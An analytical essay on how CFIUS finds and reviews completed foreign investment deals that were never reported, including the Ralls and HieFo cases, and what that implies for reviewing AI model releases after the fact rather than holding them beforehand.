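# CFIUS Review of Completed, Unreported Deals, and Whether Review After the Fact Could Replace Holds on AI Releases

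## CFIUS, completed deals and the question for AI releases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of US government agencies that examines foreign investments in American businesses and real estate for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or refer it to the President, who can prohibit it. If the companies never reported a purchase, CFIUS may review it years after it was completed, and the President may order the buyer to give up what it bought. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes a recent case. In 2020 a subsidiary of the Chinese group Suirui acquired Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display systems with customers in the US government, and did not report the purchase. President Trump prohibited it in July 2025,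 more than five years after the sale.

Under this arrangement, companies can complete a transaction first, and the government keeps the right to undo it. The same arrangement could replace a mandatory waiting period before the release of powerful AI models. Whether it would be a good replacement depends on what CFIUS can undo and how closely releasing an AI model resembles selling a company.

### Who sits on CFIUS and what it covers

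The Secretary of the Treasury chairs CFIUS. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists eight other full members: the Secretaries of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are nonvoting members. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4565*, the statute that governs CFIUS, the intelligence director analyzes the threat from a deal and has no policy role beyond that. A 2024 law added the Secretary of Agriculture for deals involving farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the farm industry. So departments that promote trade and investment decide alongside departments responsible for defense and law enforcement.

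CFIUS may act only on national security grounds, but Congress left those grounds broad. The statute lists ten considerations, including defense production, critical infrastructure and control by a foreign government, and allows any other factor that the President or CFIUS thinks appropriate. CFIUS has less freedom over which deals it reviews, because it can review only covered transactions, meaning deals within its legal authority, and the buyer or investor must be foreign.

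The oldest kind of covered transaction is a merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The statute defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting the business, whether or not the holder uses that power, and sets no minimum shareholding. Investments that do not give control can also be covered if the business works with critical technology or critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. Officials call such companies "TID U.S. businesses", for technology, infrastructure and data. The investor must also gain access to non-public technical information, a board seat or observer's place, or a part in certain decisions. CFIUS can also review some purchases and leases of real estate at ports or near sensitive government sites, certain changes in the rights of an existing foreign investor, and arrangements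 designed to evade review.

CFIUS cannot review a deal outside these categories, however serious the security risk. In 2022, the Congressional Research Service notes, the Treasury decided that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese firm's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The Treasury has since expanded the list of military bases around which CFIUS can review land deals. The investor's nationality excludes far fewer deals. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from part of the rules, but the law singles out no country for scrutiny, and many filings come from investors in allied countries.

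### Why a deal can close without review

Companies report a deal to CFIUS in one of two forms. A notice is the full form and gives a detailed account of the deal, the foreign buyer and its parent companies, and the American business's products, premises and government contracts. A declaration is the short form, which according to CFIUS guidance should generally not exceed five pages. CFIUS answers a declaration faster, though not always with a decision. Of the 140 declarations it assessed in 2025, CFIUS cleared 92, asked the companies to file a full notice in 36 cases, and replied in another 11 that it could not reach a conclusion based on the declaration. Companies also filed 207 notices of covered transactions that year.

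Most filing with CFIUS is voluntary. On its page about unreported deals, CFIUS connects this with the country's openness to foreign investment. That preference is older than the federal power to block deals under section 721, the provision on which CFIUS now rests. In a March 1975 paper (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975), the White House allowed for exceptions to openness only where "absolutely essential on national security grounds" or to protect an essential national interest. There is also a practical argument for voluntary filing. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 67 percent of covered transactions at the first stage of its process, and many of those were deals whose parties had chosen to file. A duty to report every foreign investment would presumably bring in an even larger share of harmless deals.

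There is an exception for two kinds of deal, which the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires parties to file at least 30 days before completion. In the first, an investor with substantial foreign government ownership takes a substantial interest in a TID business. The second involves critical technology that would need US authorization for export to the investor. Parties said that 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 fell under this rule.

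Almost any other deal can legally close without an official looking at it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, think some deals that affect national security probably close this way every year.

A deal closes when it is complete and ownership passes. The eCFR's *§ 800.206 Completion date* defines the completion date as the first date on which any ownership interest changes hands, or an investor's rights change in a way that could bring the deal within CFIUS's authority. A purchase in stages can therefore count as complete at the first transfer, even if the buyer acquires the rest months later.

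A non-notified transaction is a deal that may fall under CFIUS's jurisdiction but that the parties did not report to it. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since in most cases the parties had no duty to report. Lawyers writing on JD Supra use a separate term, "non-declared", for a deal whose parties skipped a mandatory declaration, which is a violation that CFIUS can penalize. In 2025 CFIUS issued two formal determinations that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules.

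By filing, companies can gain safe harbor, which protects a deal from renewed review once CFIUS has told them in writing that it has concluded all action on the deal, or once the President has announced a decision not to act. The exceptions are narrow. CFIUS may reopen a cleared deal if a party gave it false or misleading material information, or left material information out. It may also reopen a deal after a material breach of a mitigation agreement, the binding conditions under which it sometimes clears a deal, but only if it finds no other adequate remedy.

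A deal that nobody filed has no such protection. The Congressional Research Service describes its exposure to review as indefinite, which gives companies with a sensitive deal a reason to file. The only fixed time limit, in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.701 Finality of actions under section 721*, rules out divestment for deals completed before August 23, 1988.

When CFIUS gives an inconclusive answer to a declaration, the companies may close the deal, even if filing was mandatory. But because CFIUS has not concluded its action, they have no safe harbor, and the government could later order them to sell what they bought even though they told it about the deal. They can settle the matter by filing a full notice, which means a longer review.

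### From monitoring investment to undoing it

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in May 1975, mainly to monitor foreign investment. The order, reproduced in the White House's *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975), gave the committee six members under a chairman from the Treasury. They were to analyze trends in foreign investment, give guidance on advance consultations with foreign governments about those governments' major investments, and review any investment that "might have major implications for United States national interests". CFIUS could send recommendations to the National Security Council and the Economic Policy Board, but the order gave it no power to block a deal.

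Congress created that power in 1988, largely out of concern over Japanese companies' purchases of American defense firms. The Exon-Florio amendment added section 721 to the Defense Production Act of 1950 and authorized the President to suspend or prohibit foreign takeovers that threatened national security. The President soon delegated review and investigation to CFIUS, but the final decision to prohibit a deal still rests with the President.

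CFIUS itself still rested on executive orders. After a company based in the United Arab Emirates proposed to buy commercial operations at six US ports, the resulting dispute led Congress to pass the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which gave CFIUS a basis in statute.

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended CFIUS's reach to smaller investments in TID businesses and to sensitive real estate, and it provided for mandatory declarations. It also requires CFIUS to maintain a process for identifying covered transactions that lack a notice or declaration, so far as "information is reasonably available". CFIUS's annual report to Congress must describe the methods it uses to find these deals, possible improvements and the resources they would take, and must give the number of deals it identified and the number it flagged for further review.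 The Treasury has had dedicated staff for this work since 2020.

The duty is modest, because Congress required a process and regular reports on it but set no standard for how many unreported deals CFIUS has to find. The words "reasonably available" also allow the process to miss deals that leave little public trace. CFIUS may still review such a deal if it learns of it by other means, but it cannot review a deal that no official knows about.

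### What the comparison with AI asks

A government can examine a powerful AI model before or after its release. Under a pre-release hold, the developer may not release the model until the government has examined it. This protects the public from exposure before the examination, but it delays every model under the rule, including harmless ones. Under review after the fact, developers release on their own schedule, and the government examines the models that worry it and orders a remedy where it finds a danger. If the government seldom intervened, most developers would lose no time, but the public would be exposed to any dangerous model from its release until the order.

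CFIUS relies only partly on review after the fact. Mandatory filing works as a short hold, because the parties must report a deal 30 days before completion and generally cannot close sooner unless CFIUS responds first. CFIUS may also suspend a pending deal during its review or investigation. It depends entirely on later action only when a deal has already closed. Anyone who cites CFIUS as a precedent for doing without holds has to account for Congress's decision, after thirty years of section 721, to make filing mandatory for deals involving foreign governments and critical technology.

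Still, CFIUS does act on closed deals. A later order can prevent future harm and sometimes repair past harm, but some harm can't be reversed. A court or an agency can order a company's owner to transfer the shares to someone else, because the company still exists and its owner can be identified. But the buyer may already have studied the company's designs or copied its customer data, and a second sale would not undo that. CFIUS encourages companies in doubt to approach it early because, it says, security risks are typically easier for everyone involved to address before closing than after.

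For an AI model, the answer depends first on the form of the release. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a contracted cloud provider controls. Users send requests to those servers and never possess the model, so the developer can cut off their access. Ending access after a release is a withdrawal. The US government has already brought one about, through a June 2026 order that took two models made by the AI company Anthropic offline. After a withdrawal, users still have whatever the model already produced for them.

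Open weights are a model's numerical parameters, published so that anyone can download, copy and run the model. The developer can take down its own copy but cannot disable the copies on other people's machines. The order to give up Jupiter Systems had to reach only one owner, whereas an order against widely copied weights would have to reach every holder, including many unknown to the developer and some abroad.

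How quickly the government acts also matters, since a remedy that would have worked in the first week may be useless after a year. CFIUS asked Jupiter's owner for a filing in 2024, four years after the purchase. The company could still be sold, but a model's weights could have spread widely in far less time, and even a hosted model could have done much of its harm before anyone cut off access. The case for making every developer wait is therefore strongest where a release is hard to undo or does its damage quickly, and weakens to the extent that the government can find and withdraw a dangerous model in time.

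## How CFIUS finds deals that were never filed

The Treasury is mostly responsible for finding unreported deals, with help from the other member agencies. They found thousands of deals in 2025 that might have fallen under CFIUS's authority, which led to nine requests for a filing, according to that year's CFIUS *Annual Report to Congress*.

### Where the leads come from

For 2025, CFIUS listed its sources as referrals from other agencies, public tips, classified reporting, media reports, companies' own disclosures, notifications from Congress, commercial databases and "other sources". Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2020 did not mention classified reporting or companies' own disclosures, which were first listed for 2023. CFIUS may well have used intelligence before then without mentioning it.

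A database can show only what somebody has already made public. CFIUS does not name the databases it uses for routine monitoring, but a separate study in the 2025 report gives an idea of their limits. For that study, which covers investors from countries that boycott Israel, the Treasury used a financial database called PitchBook. It lists each deal's date, the countries of the buyer and target, the target's line of business and, for most deals, the price and percentage acquired. Treasury staff could not establish a price for ten of the 13 deals the study found. The fields that CFIUS describes also do not include board observers or access to technical information, rights that can bring a small investment under its authority.

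Tips can fill some of these gaps, because employees and competitors often know things that no database records. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* (2025) advises companies not to discount the public tip line, especially in a competitive bid, presumably because a losing bidder has a motive to use it. The Treasury runs a mailbox for tips, and in 2020 and 2021 CFIUS suggested that it would find more deals if more people knew about the mailbox. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2024 mentions a deal that CFIUS first learned of from a tip and that the President later prohibited.

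Some companies report themselves to CFIUS. In 2023 it received its first voluntary disclosure from a company that may have failed to make a mandatory declaration, and it was still receiving such disclosures in 2025. The annual figures do not break leads down by source, so outsiders cannot tell whether most of the useful ones come from databases, intelligence agencies or competitors.

### From a lead to a request

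The first screening removes nearly every deal. CFIUS is looking for deals that both may be covered transactions and may raise national security considerations. A foreign buyer's takeover of an American bakery is probably a covered transaction, but it is unlikely to raise such considerations. The member agencies do part of this screening themselves, each under its own procedures.

Officials then investigate the remaining deals internally to decide which ones deserve an official inquiry. (This step is separate from the formal "investigation" of up to 45 days that can follow CFIUS's review of a filed deal.) In an official inquiry, the Treasury questions the companies. If CFIUS concludes from the answers that the deal is covered and may raise national security considerations, it can ask for a filing. The companies may refuse, but any CFIUS agency can then start a review without one.

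Some companies, including two in 2025, file as soon as they hear from the Treasury, before CFIUS formally asks. CFIUS's reports for both 2020 and 2025 state that companies respond to a request for information by filing a notice "in most instances". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figures, which show 62 inquiries but only 11 filings requested or volunteered. The sentence may be left over from a time when it described the practice accurately.

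It is unclear how many people do this work. The hiring sections of the annual reports give no headcount, and Mondaq's *CFIUS 2021 Annual Report* refers to "dozens of staff" hired since the 2018 reform without giving a source. In 2022 the Treasury was starting to recruit people for their technical expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and the natural sciences. In 2025 it added an Office of Research and Analysis, whose scientists, engineers and data specialists help investigate and review foreign investments.

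CFIUS reveals less about its tools, except that it is evaluating new ones. Congress requires it to describe possible improvements. In its public sections on unreported deals, CFIUS mentions more hiring, training, data and coordination, but gives no budget or number of posts for any of them.

### The figures since 2020

CFIUS's 2020 annual report was the first to include statistics on unreported deals, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2020 Annual Report* (2021). The table shows six years of these statistics.

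| Year | Potential deals considered | Investigated internally | Put forward to CFIUS, or inquiries opened | Filings requested | Filed after contact, before a formal request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | not given | 117 put forward | 17 | not given |
| 2021 | not given | not given | 135 put forward | 8 | not given |
| 2022 | thousands | not given | 84 put forward | 11, plus 8 on deals identified in earlier years | not given |
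| 2023 | thousands | not given | 60 inquiries | 13 | 3 |
| 2024 | thousands | 98 | 76 inquiries | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | thousands | 90 | 62 inquiries | 9 | 2 |

The fourth column contains two different counts. Through 2022, CFIUS counted deals that staff had "put forward to the Committee for consideration". Since its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2023, it has counted official inquiries that the Treasury opened. It is unclear how the two counts relate. The law firm Linklaters wrote in *CFIUS's 2021 Annual Report to Congress* that it could not tell whether the 135 deals of 2021 included every deal whose parties had received questions or only those where the answers justified a referral. If they were only the referrals, the Treasury questioned the parties to more than 135 deals that year, and the later decline in inquiries is steeper than it looks. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual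 Report* (2025) compares the 84 deals of 2022 directly with the 60 inquiries of 2023 and calls the difference a drop. Inquiries may have fallen, but these figures alone cannot establish that because they count different things.

The numbers of requests are also hard to compare across years. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2022 separates 11 requests on deals identified that year from eight on deals identified earlier, but later reports make no such distinction. The 13 requests in 2023 are therefore a small rise if compared with the 11, but a substantial fall if compared with all 19. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2021 gives eight requests from 135 deals, or only 6 percent, but some of the eight requests made in 2022 on earlier deals presumably concerned deals identified in 2021. If all of them did, the share for 2021 would be 12 percent.

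The stages can be compared only for 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the Treasury opened inquiries into 78 percent of the deals it had investigated, and the number of formal requests for filings equaled 16 percent of the number of inquiries. In 2025 the figures were 69 and 15 percent. Including companies that filed before a formal request, about 22 percent of inquiries produced a filing in 2024 and 18 percent in 2025. These percentages are approximate because a request made in January may well follow an inquiry opened the previous autumn.

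The first screening eliminates a far larger share of deals than any later step. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so CFIUS investigated at most 4.5 percent of the potential deals it identified in 2025 and requested a filing for fewer than one in 200. The true shares could be much smaller. CFIUS does not publish the exact number of potential deals, which is the figure most needed to judge the screening.

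The government shutdown makes the 2025 figures harder to interpret. CFIUS writes that lapses in federal funding stopped the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total and delayed its acceptance of new ones, and that agencies worked through "considerable staffing shortages". Inquiries fell by 14 from the year before and requests by three. The lapses probably contributed to these declines, but CFIUS does not connect them with the figures on unreported deals, and a drop of three requests could easily be chance.

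### What the 2024 rule added

Until December 26, 2024, CFIUS could ask the parties to an unreported deal only for the information it needed to decide whether the deal was covered. A rule that the Treasury published that November (Federal Register, 2024) lets CFIUS also require information about whether the deal may raise national security considerations and whether the parties had to file a declaration. Under the old rule, a company might have had to explain who owned its shares and who appointed its directors. CFIUS can now also ask about its government customers, for example.

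The rule also applies to "other persons." The Treasury's examples were banks, underwriters and companies that provide services to the parties. CFIUS can obtain the information by subpoena, a legally binding demand, if it deems that appropriate. *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*, by the law firm White & Case, describes this subpoena authority as broad. The Treasury pointed out that the Defense Production Act already let CFIUS obtain information from any person where necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer section 721. The rule spelled out how this power applies to deals that nobody has filed and raised the penalties for violations.

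One commenter on the draft objected that the power over third parties had no limit and wanted the Treasury to require a connection to a particular deal. The Treasury declined to change the text, replying that every request must serve one of the purposes in the rule and that CFIUS will consider how the third party is related to the deal. Another commenter feared that companies would have to answer questions about deals outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. The Treasury answered that CFIUS asks only once it has determined that a deal "may be a covered transaction and may raise national security considerations". This doesn't fully meet the objection, because CFIUS asks partly to find out whether a deal is covered, and some companies will therefore answer questions about deals that are outside its jurisdiction.

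The Treasury expected the extra fact-finding to help CFIUS decide which deals to request filings for, and to benefit companies as well as national security. If it works, CFIUS will close some inquiries after a satisfactory answer where it would previously have requested a filing, so a fall in requests would be a good sign. The share of inquiries that led to a request fell slightly in 2025, the first full year under the rule, but the drop was far too small to show an effect.

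These powers help only after CFIUS has noticed a deal. Under the rule, a bank that has financed 30 foreign acquisitions must respond when CFIUS asks about a particular one, but it has no duty to send CFIUS a list of them.

### Careful selection or weak coverage

Nine requests out of thousands of potential deals could mean that CFIUS selects well. Most foreign investment is harmless, and many of the deals in the first count probably fall outside CFIUS's authority. A competent screening process would therefore produce few requests and spare many companies a pointless review. CFIUS itself refers to a "targeted approach". The law firm Shearman & Sterling concluded from the 2022 figures that review of unreported deals was becoming more effective (*2022 CFIUS Annual Report Announces Record Filings, More Investigations, More Mitigation*, 2023). Hunton (2023), another law firm, found it hard to infer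 anything from the change since 2021 because CFIUS was still clearing a backlog.

Some evidence suggests that CFIUS tends to pursue deals that do pose national security risks. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) stated that unreported deals had often required mitigation or other measures to resolve such risks, and CFIUS repeated the point about mitigation in its report for 2023. If officials were choosing deals more or less at random, they would seldom find risks that needed a remedy. But this evidence covers only the deals they chose, so it can't show whether CFIUS found every dangerous deal or only one in ten.

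The less flattering reading is that CFIUS investigates about as many deals as its staff can manage and misses many others. The deal that the President prohibited after a public tip fits this reading, since it suggests that an outsider alerted CFIUS to a serious case before the agencies or the databases had picked it up. Linklaters' *Slowing Down in More Ways than One* estimated that CFIUS reviewed or assessed 321 distinct transactions of all kinds in 2022, and noted that newer systems in the United Kingdom and several European countries were handling many more. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a country can have more reviews simply because it requires more companies to file.

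Nobody outside the government knows how many dangerous deals CFIUS missed. Some may never have been among the thousands it counted, and others may have been counted but dropped at the first screening. CFIUS could estimate the second group by fully investigating a random sample of the deals it had screened out, but its public sections on unreported deals describe no such check. The study of boycotting countries found 13 deals, and CFIUS states that all of them had gone through either a formal review or the procedures for unreported deals. But the study drew its list from CFIUS's own records and a commercial database, so it left out any deal that was in neither.

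A government that reviewed AI models after release would find them more easily than CFIUS finds unfiled deals, because developers normally announce public releases. It would still have to decide which models to examine closely, and like CFIUS, it could not tell from its list of interventions how many dangerous models it had missed.

CFIUS also publishes no figures on how long detection usually takes. The closest it comes is reporting the share of its work on unreported transactions that went to deals from before the 2018 reform, which fell from about 80 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2021 and less than 1 percent in 2022. CFIUS said it had by then turned mainly to more recent investments. The drop, which came as the team grew, is real progress, but "more recent" could still mean several years old. CFIUS requested a filing on the Jupiter Systems purchase the year after it had reported the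 old cases nearly finished, and four years after the sale. The annual figures don't show how much of those four years passed before anyone in the government noticed the deal, and how much went on inquiries afterward.

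## How a closed deal is reviewed, from first inquiry to presidential order

Most inquiries into unreported deals end after the Treasury asks its questions. If an inquiry goes further, the deal enters the same review, with the same deadlines, as a deal reported before closing. But the buyer already owns the business during the review, so the government can undo the deal only by making the buyer give up property.

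### Who can open a review

The rules are in section 800.501 of the CFIUS regulations, which FindLaw reproduces. If CFIUS determines that an unreported deal is covered, its staff chairperson, a Treasury official, may ask the parties to file a notice. They prepare the same document and pay the same fee as companies that file voluntarily, and they can submit a draft first. The staff chairperson then checks that the notice is complete. The review period begins only when CFIUS accepts the notice, so the parties can spend weeks preparing it before any review deadline starts to run.

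If the parties refuse to file, any member of CFIUS, or a member's designee of at least Under Secretary rank, can file an agency notice instead. The member needs only "reason to believe" that the deal is covered and may raise national security considerations. An agency notice counts as accepted as soon as the staff chairperson receives it, so the deadlines start running immediately.

### How long a closed deal stays open to review

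Most unreported deals do stay open to review indefinitely, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but section 800.501 puts time limits on agency notices.

| Step | Deals it applies to | Time limit, counted from completion | Who can go past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS asks the parties to file | Unreported deals | None | Not applicable |
| A CFIUS member files an agency notice | Unreported deals, and cleared deals that CFIUS has grounds to reopen | Three years | The chair of CFIUS, after consulting the other members |
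| A CFIUS member files an agency notice | Investments by exempt foreign investors who later lose their exemption | One year | The chair, after consulting the other members, but never beyond three years |

The three-year limit in the second row mainly changes who can open a review. Two years after closing, the Secretary of Defense can open one even if the Treasury doesn't want to. After three years, only the Secretary of the Treasury, as chair of CFIUS, can open one. The Secretary must consult the other members but doesn't need their consent. The rule sets no deadline for doing this, and it doesn't require the danger to be greater than for a recent deal.

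Four years after the sale of Jupiter Systems, CFIUS asked its owner to file. If the owner had refused, the other agencies could not have opened a review themselves, and whether the case went ahead would have depended on the Treasury Secretary.

The same limit applies when CFIUS wants to reopen a deal it has cleared, for instance because a party gave it false information. After three years, a company that misled CFIUS is therefore protected only from the other agencies.

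The third row covers a small group of investors from a few allied countries who qualified for an exemption and then stopped qualifying. To act after the first year, the chair must determine that the deal may threaten national security because the investor no longer meets the criteria. Section 800.501 permanently bars an agency notice only in this case. Ordinary unreported deals have no such protection apart from the 1988 cutoff.

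Companies are therefore right to treat their exposure as permanent, although after three years it depends on a single official. The Treasury could also change the three-year limit without going back to Congress, because the limit is set by regulation.

### The deadlines and the four outcomes

After accepting a notice, CFIUS has 45 days to review the deal and can then investigate for up to 45 more. According to the Congressional Research Service, a deal goes to investigation if it poses a threat that CFIUS has not yet mitigated, if a foreign government controls the buyer, or if the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. CFIUS also opens investigations because it needs more time. In 2024, more than half of all notices went to investigation. CFIUS may add 15 days in "extraordinary circumstances". If it refers the deal to the President, the President has 15 days to decide.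 If every stage runs to its limit, the process takes 105 days from acceptance, or 120 with the extension.

In practice the process can take longer. In 49 cases in 2024, the parties withdrew their notice during the investigation, and most of them filed again, which restarts the deadlines. The deadlines stop when CFIUS loses its funding, as happened in 2025. Delay hurts a buyer who is still waiting to take over, but after closing the buyer already has the business, and delay prolongs whatever risk the government is worried about.

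The Treasury and a second agency lead the assessment, using the intelligence director's analysis of the threat. They consider threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat depends on whether the buyer has the intent and ability to harm national security. Vulnerability depends on whether the American business's products, data or location might give a hostile owner an opportunity to do so. Consequence is the damage that could follow if the owner took that opportunity. The sale of even a sensitive defense supplier may be safe if the buyer is trusted.

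The regulations give no formula for combining threat, vulnerability and consequence, so officials have wide discretion. In a 2022 order, President Biden told them to consider supply chains, cybersecurity and investment trends across an industry, among other things. Considering these trends may make a modest purchase look more dangerous if it follows several similar ones.

CFIUS clears a deal if no security concern remains unresolved, including when another law already deals with the problem. If a concern remains, CFIUS can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, as it did for 25 notices in 2024, or 12 percent of the total. If no conditions would be adequate, it may refer the deal to the President, unless the parties abandon it first.

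Parties abandoned seven deals in 2024 because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they rejected its conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service. That figure does not separate pending deals from closed ones. For a closed deal, abandonment must mean selling or returning what the buyer acquired. An owner may well prefer this to a referral to the President, who must announce a decision publicly, because CFIUS must, with some exceptions, keep even the existence of a filing confidential. Some owners of closed deals may therefore have sold under pressure from CFIUS without the public hearing of it.

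### Restrictions while the review is under way

CFIUS cannot suspend a deal that has already closed, but Section 721 allows it to impose conditions on the parties to limit the risk until it finishes its work or the President acts. These interim measures can at least stop a buyer from learning more about the business. They may matter more than the final order if the risk grows with each day of access. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a power to restrict access to a hosted model while officials were still examining it.

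### What the President must find

The President may suspend or prohibit a deal, and may order divestment if it has closed, after making two findings. The first is that there is credible evidence that the foreign owner "might take action that threatens to impair" national security. The second is that laws other than section 721 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act do not give adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the risk. The emergency powers act allows the President to block transactions during a declared emergency.

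The first finding is easy to make. The owner need not have done anything wrong or caused any harm, and "might" requires only a possibility supported by credible evidence. The second finding limits the President's power in principle, because it makes section 721 a last resort, but the President judges whether the alternatives are adequate.

A President can also revisit an earlier decision. Trump reopened the review of the purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel and reversed Biden's order prohibiting it.

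### What Ralls won in court

The main ruling on how far courts can examine such orders is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). In March 2012 Ralls, an American corporation, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in north-central Oregon. CFIUS had jurisdiction because both of Ralls's owners were Chinese nationals. Ralls had not sought approval before buying. The sites were near a US Navy installation, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) reports that one was inside restricted airspace.

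CFIUS found out about the purchase and insisted on reviewing it, and Ralls filed a notice on June 28. At the end of the first review period, which then lasted 30 days, CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop all construction and operations, clear the sites of everything it had stored there and stay away from them. Ralls still owned the companies, but it could not complete a sale until it had removed everything on the sites, including the concrete foundations, notified CFIUS and given it ten business days to object.

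Ralls sued CFIUS over its order. Later in 2012, President Obama prohibited the purchase and ordered Ralls to divest, and Ralls extended its lawsuit to that order. According to the law firm Skadden (2014), the district court dismissed the claims against CFIUS as moot because the President's order had replaced CFIUS's. The court also rejected Ralls's constitutional challenge to the President's order.

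The appeals court reversed both rulings in July 2014. Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's action, but the judges found no clear evidence that Congress had also meant to bar a constitutional claim about the procedure that led to it. Ralls had such a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking property without due process of law.

The D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls acquired full property rights in the wind farms under state law at closing, and that it did not waive those rights by failing to seek CFIUS approval first. The court also ruled that the government could not escape its constitutional duties by announcing in advance that it might take property later.

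Ralls could submit evidence to CFIUS and talk to its officials, but it could not see the evidence it had to answer. The court held that this fell short of due process, and that before the President decides, the owner must be told of the official action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and have a chance to rebut that evidence.

This protection is limited. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that Ralls did not ask the court to decide whether its purchase threatened national security or whether the President should have prohibited it. The court treated the President's determination as beyond judicial review. The government may also withhold classified evidence, so if its strongest evidence is classified, the owner can answer only the weaker part of the case. The ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014),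 the appeals court returned the case to the district court with instructions to give Ralls the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to respond.

The ruling also revived Ralls's claims against the interim order from CFIUS. Such an order may last only weeks before the President acts, so courts could rarely rule in time if the President's decision always ended the case. But the appeals court left it to the district court to decide whether CFIUS had exceeded its powers. It also declined to rule on executive privilege, the government's claim that it may keep certain internal material confidential. The law firm Akin Gump listed the privilege issue among the questions still open after the decision.

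Privilege made little difference to Ralls. Lawyers writing on Mondaq reported that the government handed over "voluminous unclassified evidence" and claimed privilege only for parts of two documents. This surprised them, and they said CFIUS might not be as forthcoming in cases with different facts.

Ralls differed from most parties before CFIUS because it had already completed its purchase, so its constitutional claim rested on property it owned. It is less clear whether a buyer with a pending deal has the same right. A government that waits until after closing may therefore face stronger legal claims than one that requires approval first.

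### HieFo's purchase from EMCORE

On April 30, 2024, EMCORE, a New Jersey company, sold its chip business to HieFo Corporation. The sale included operations in Alhambra, California, where EMCORE made wafers of indium phosphide, a semiconductor used in lasers that transmit data within and between data centers. EMCORE put the price at $2.92 million. HieFo had paid $1 million of that earlier and paid the rest at closing. It also took on some of the business's liabilities.

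Hogan Lovells' *U.S. forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer* describes the sale as a management buyout, in which former EMCORE employees set up a company to buy the business. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026) names Genzao Zhang and Harry Moore as HieFo's founders. HieFo is a Delaware company based in California, but, like Ralls, it counted as foreign because of who controlled it. President Trump's order refers to "a citizen of the People's Republic of China" without naming the person.

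The parties did not report the deal. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* says that the team that looks for unreported transactions found it, and that HieFo filed only after that team had investigated. Less than three years had passed since closing, so any CFIUS member could have filed an agency notice if HieFo had refused to file.

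CFIUS identified two risks: access to EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and the possibility that the new owner would divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. The Treasury didn't publish its analysis, but these risks fit the three-part test reasonably well. The threat would come from Chinese control, the vulnerability from the technology and the plant, and the consequence from losing either. The know-how risk is harder to assess from outside because former EMCORE employees ran the buyout and presumably knew much of the technology already. Neither the order nor the Treasury's statement explains how much the purchase added.

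The President signed the order on January 2, 2026, 612 days (just over 20 months) after the deal closed. A full 105-day process would account for only about a sixth of that. The Treasury has not disclosed when officials noticed the deal or when HieFo filed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest went to detection, inquiry or review. Funding lapses or a second filing may also have added time. The order and the Treasury's statement mention no interim measures before January 2. CFIUS may have imposed some confidentially, or HieFo may have run the business without restrictions for the whole 20 months.

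In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* (2026), Trump made both required findings and prohibited the purchase. He gave HieFo 180 days, until July 1, 2026, to divest everything it had acquired, including contracts, inventory, equipment and intellectual property. CFIUS could extend the deadline.

Restrictions applied from the first day. HieFo could not give anyone outside its staff access to the plant, products, records or non-public technical information without written approval from CFIUS. It also could not reorganize or move assets in ways that would obstruct the divestment. Every week it had to certify its compliance and report its progress toward a sale. CFIUS could inspect the premises, copy records, interview employees and add further conditions.

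These terms were much milder than those for Ralls, which had to leave its sites. HieFo's employees could keep working, so the business would still be worth something to a buyer. But the restrictions on outsiders did not affect the technical knowledge that people inside HieFo already had.

HieFo also had to tell CFIUS who the buyer was and give it 30 days to object. CFIUS could consider whether the buyer was American and whether it had business or family ties to HieFo or its staff. After completing the sale, HieFo had to certify that it had transferred or destroyed all the intellectual property covered by the order, including copies. CFIUS then had 90 days to verify the divestment and confirm it in writing.

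The sale has taken place. On March 3, 2026, 60 days after the order, the American chip company Semtech (2026) announced that it had acquired HieFo for about $34 million in cash. It said CFIUS had reviewed the purchase and not objected. The price was nearly 12 times what HieFo had paid EMCORE, but Semtech bought the whole company, including whatever HieFo had added since 2024.

Semtech's announcement does not mention the written confirmation that CFIUS must send once it is satisfied that a divestment is complete. Public statements make it easy to confirm a change of owner, but not the destruction of every leftover copy of a chip design. If HieFo certified the divestment on the day of the announcement, CFIUS had until June 1 to finish checking. Semtech announced its purchase about 22 months after HieFo took over the business.

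## What happens after a divestment order

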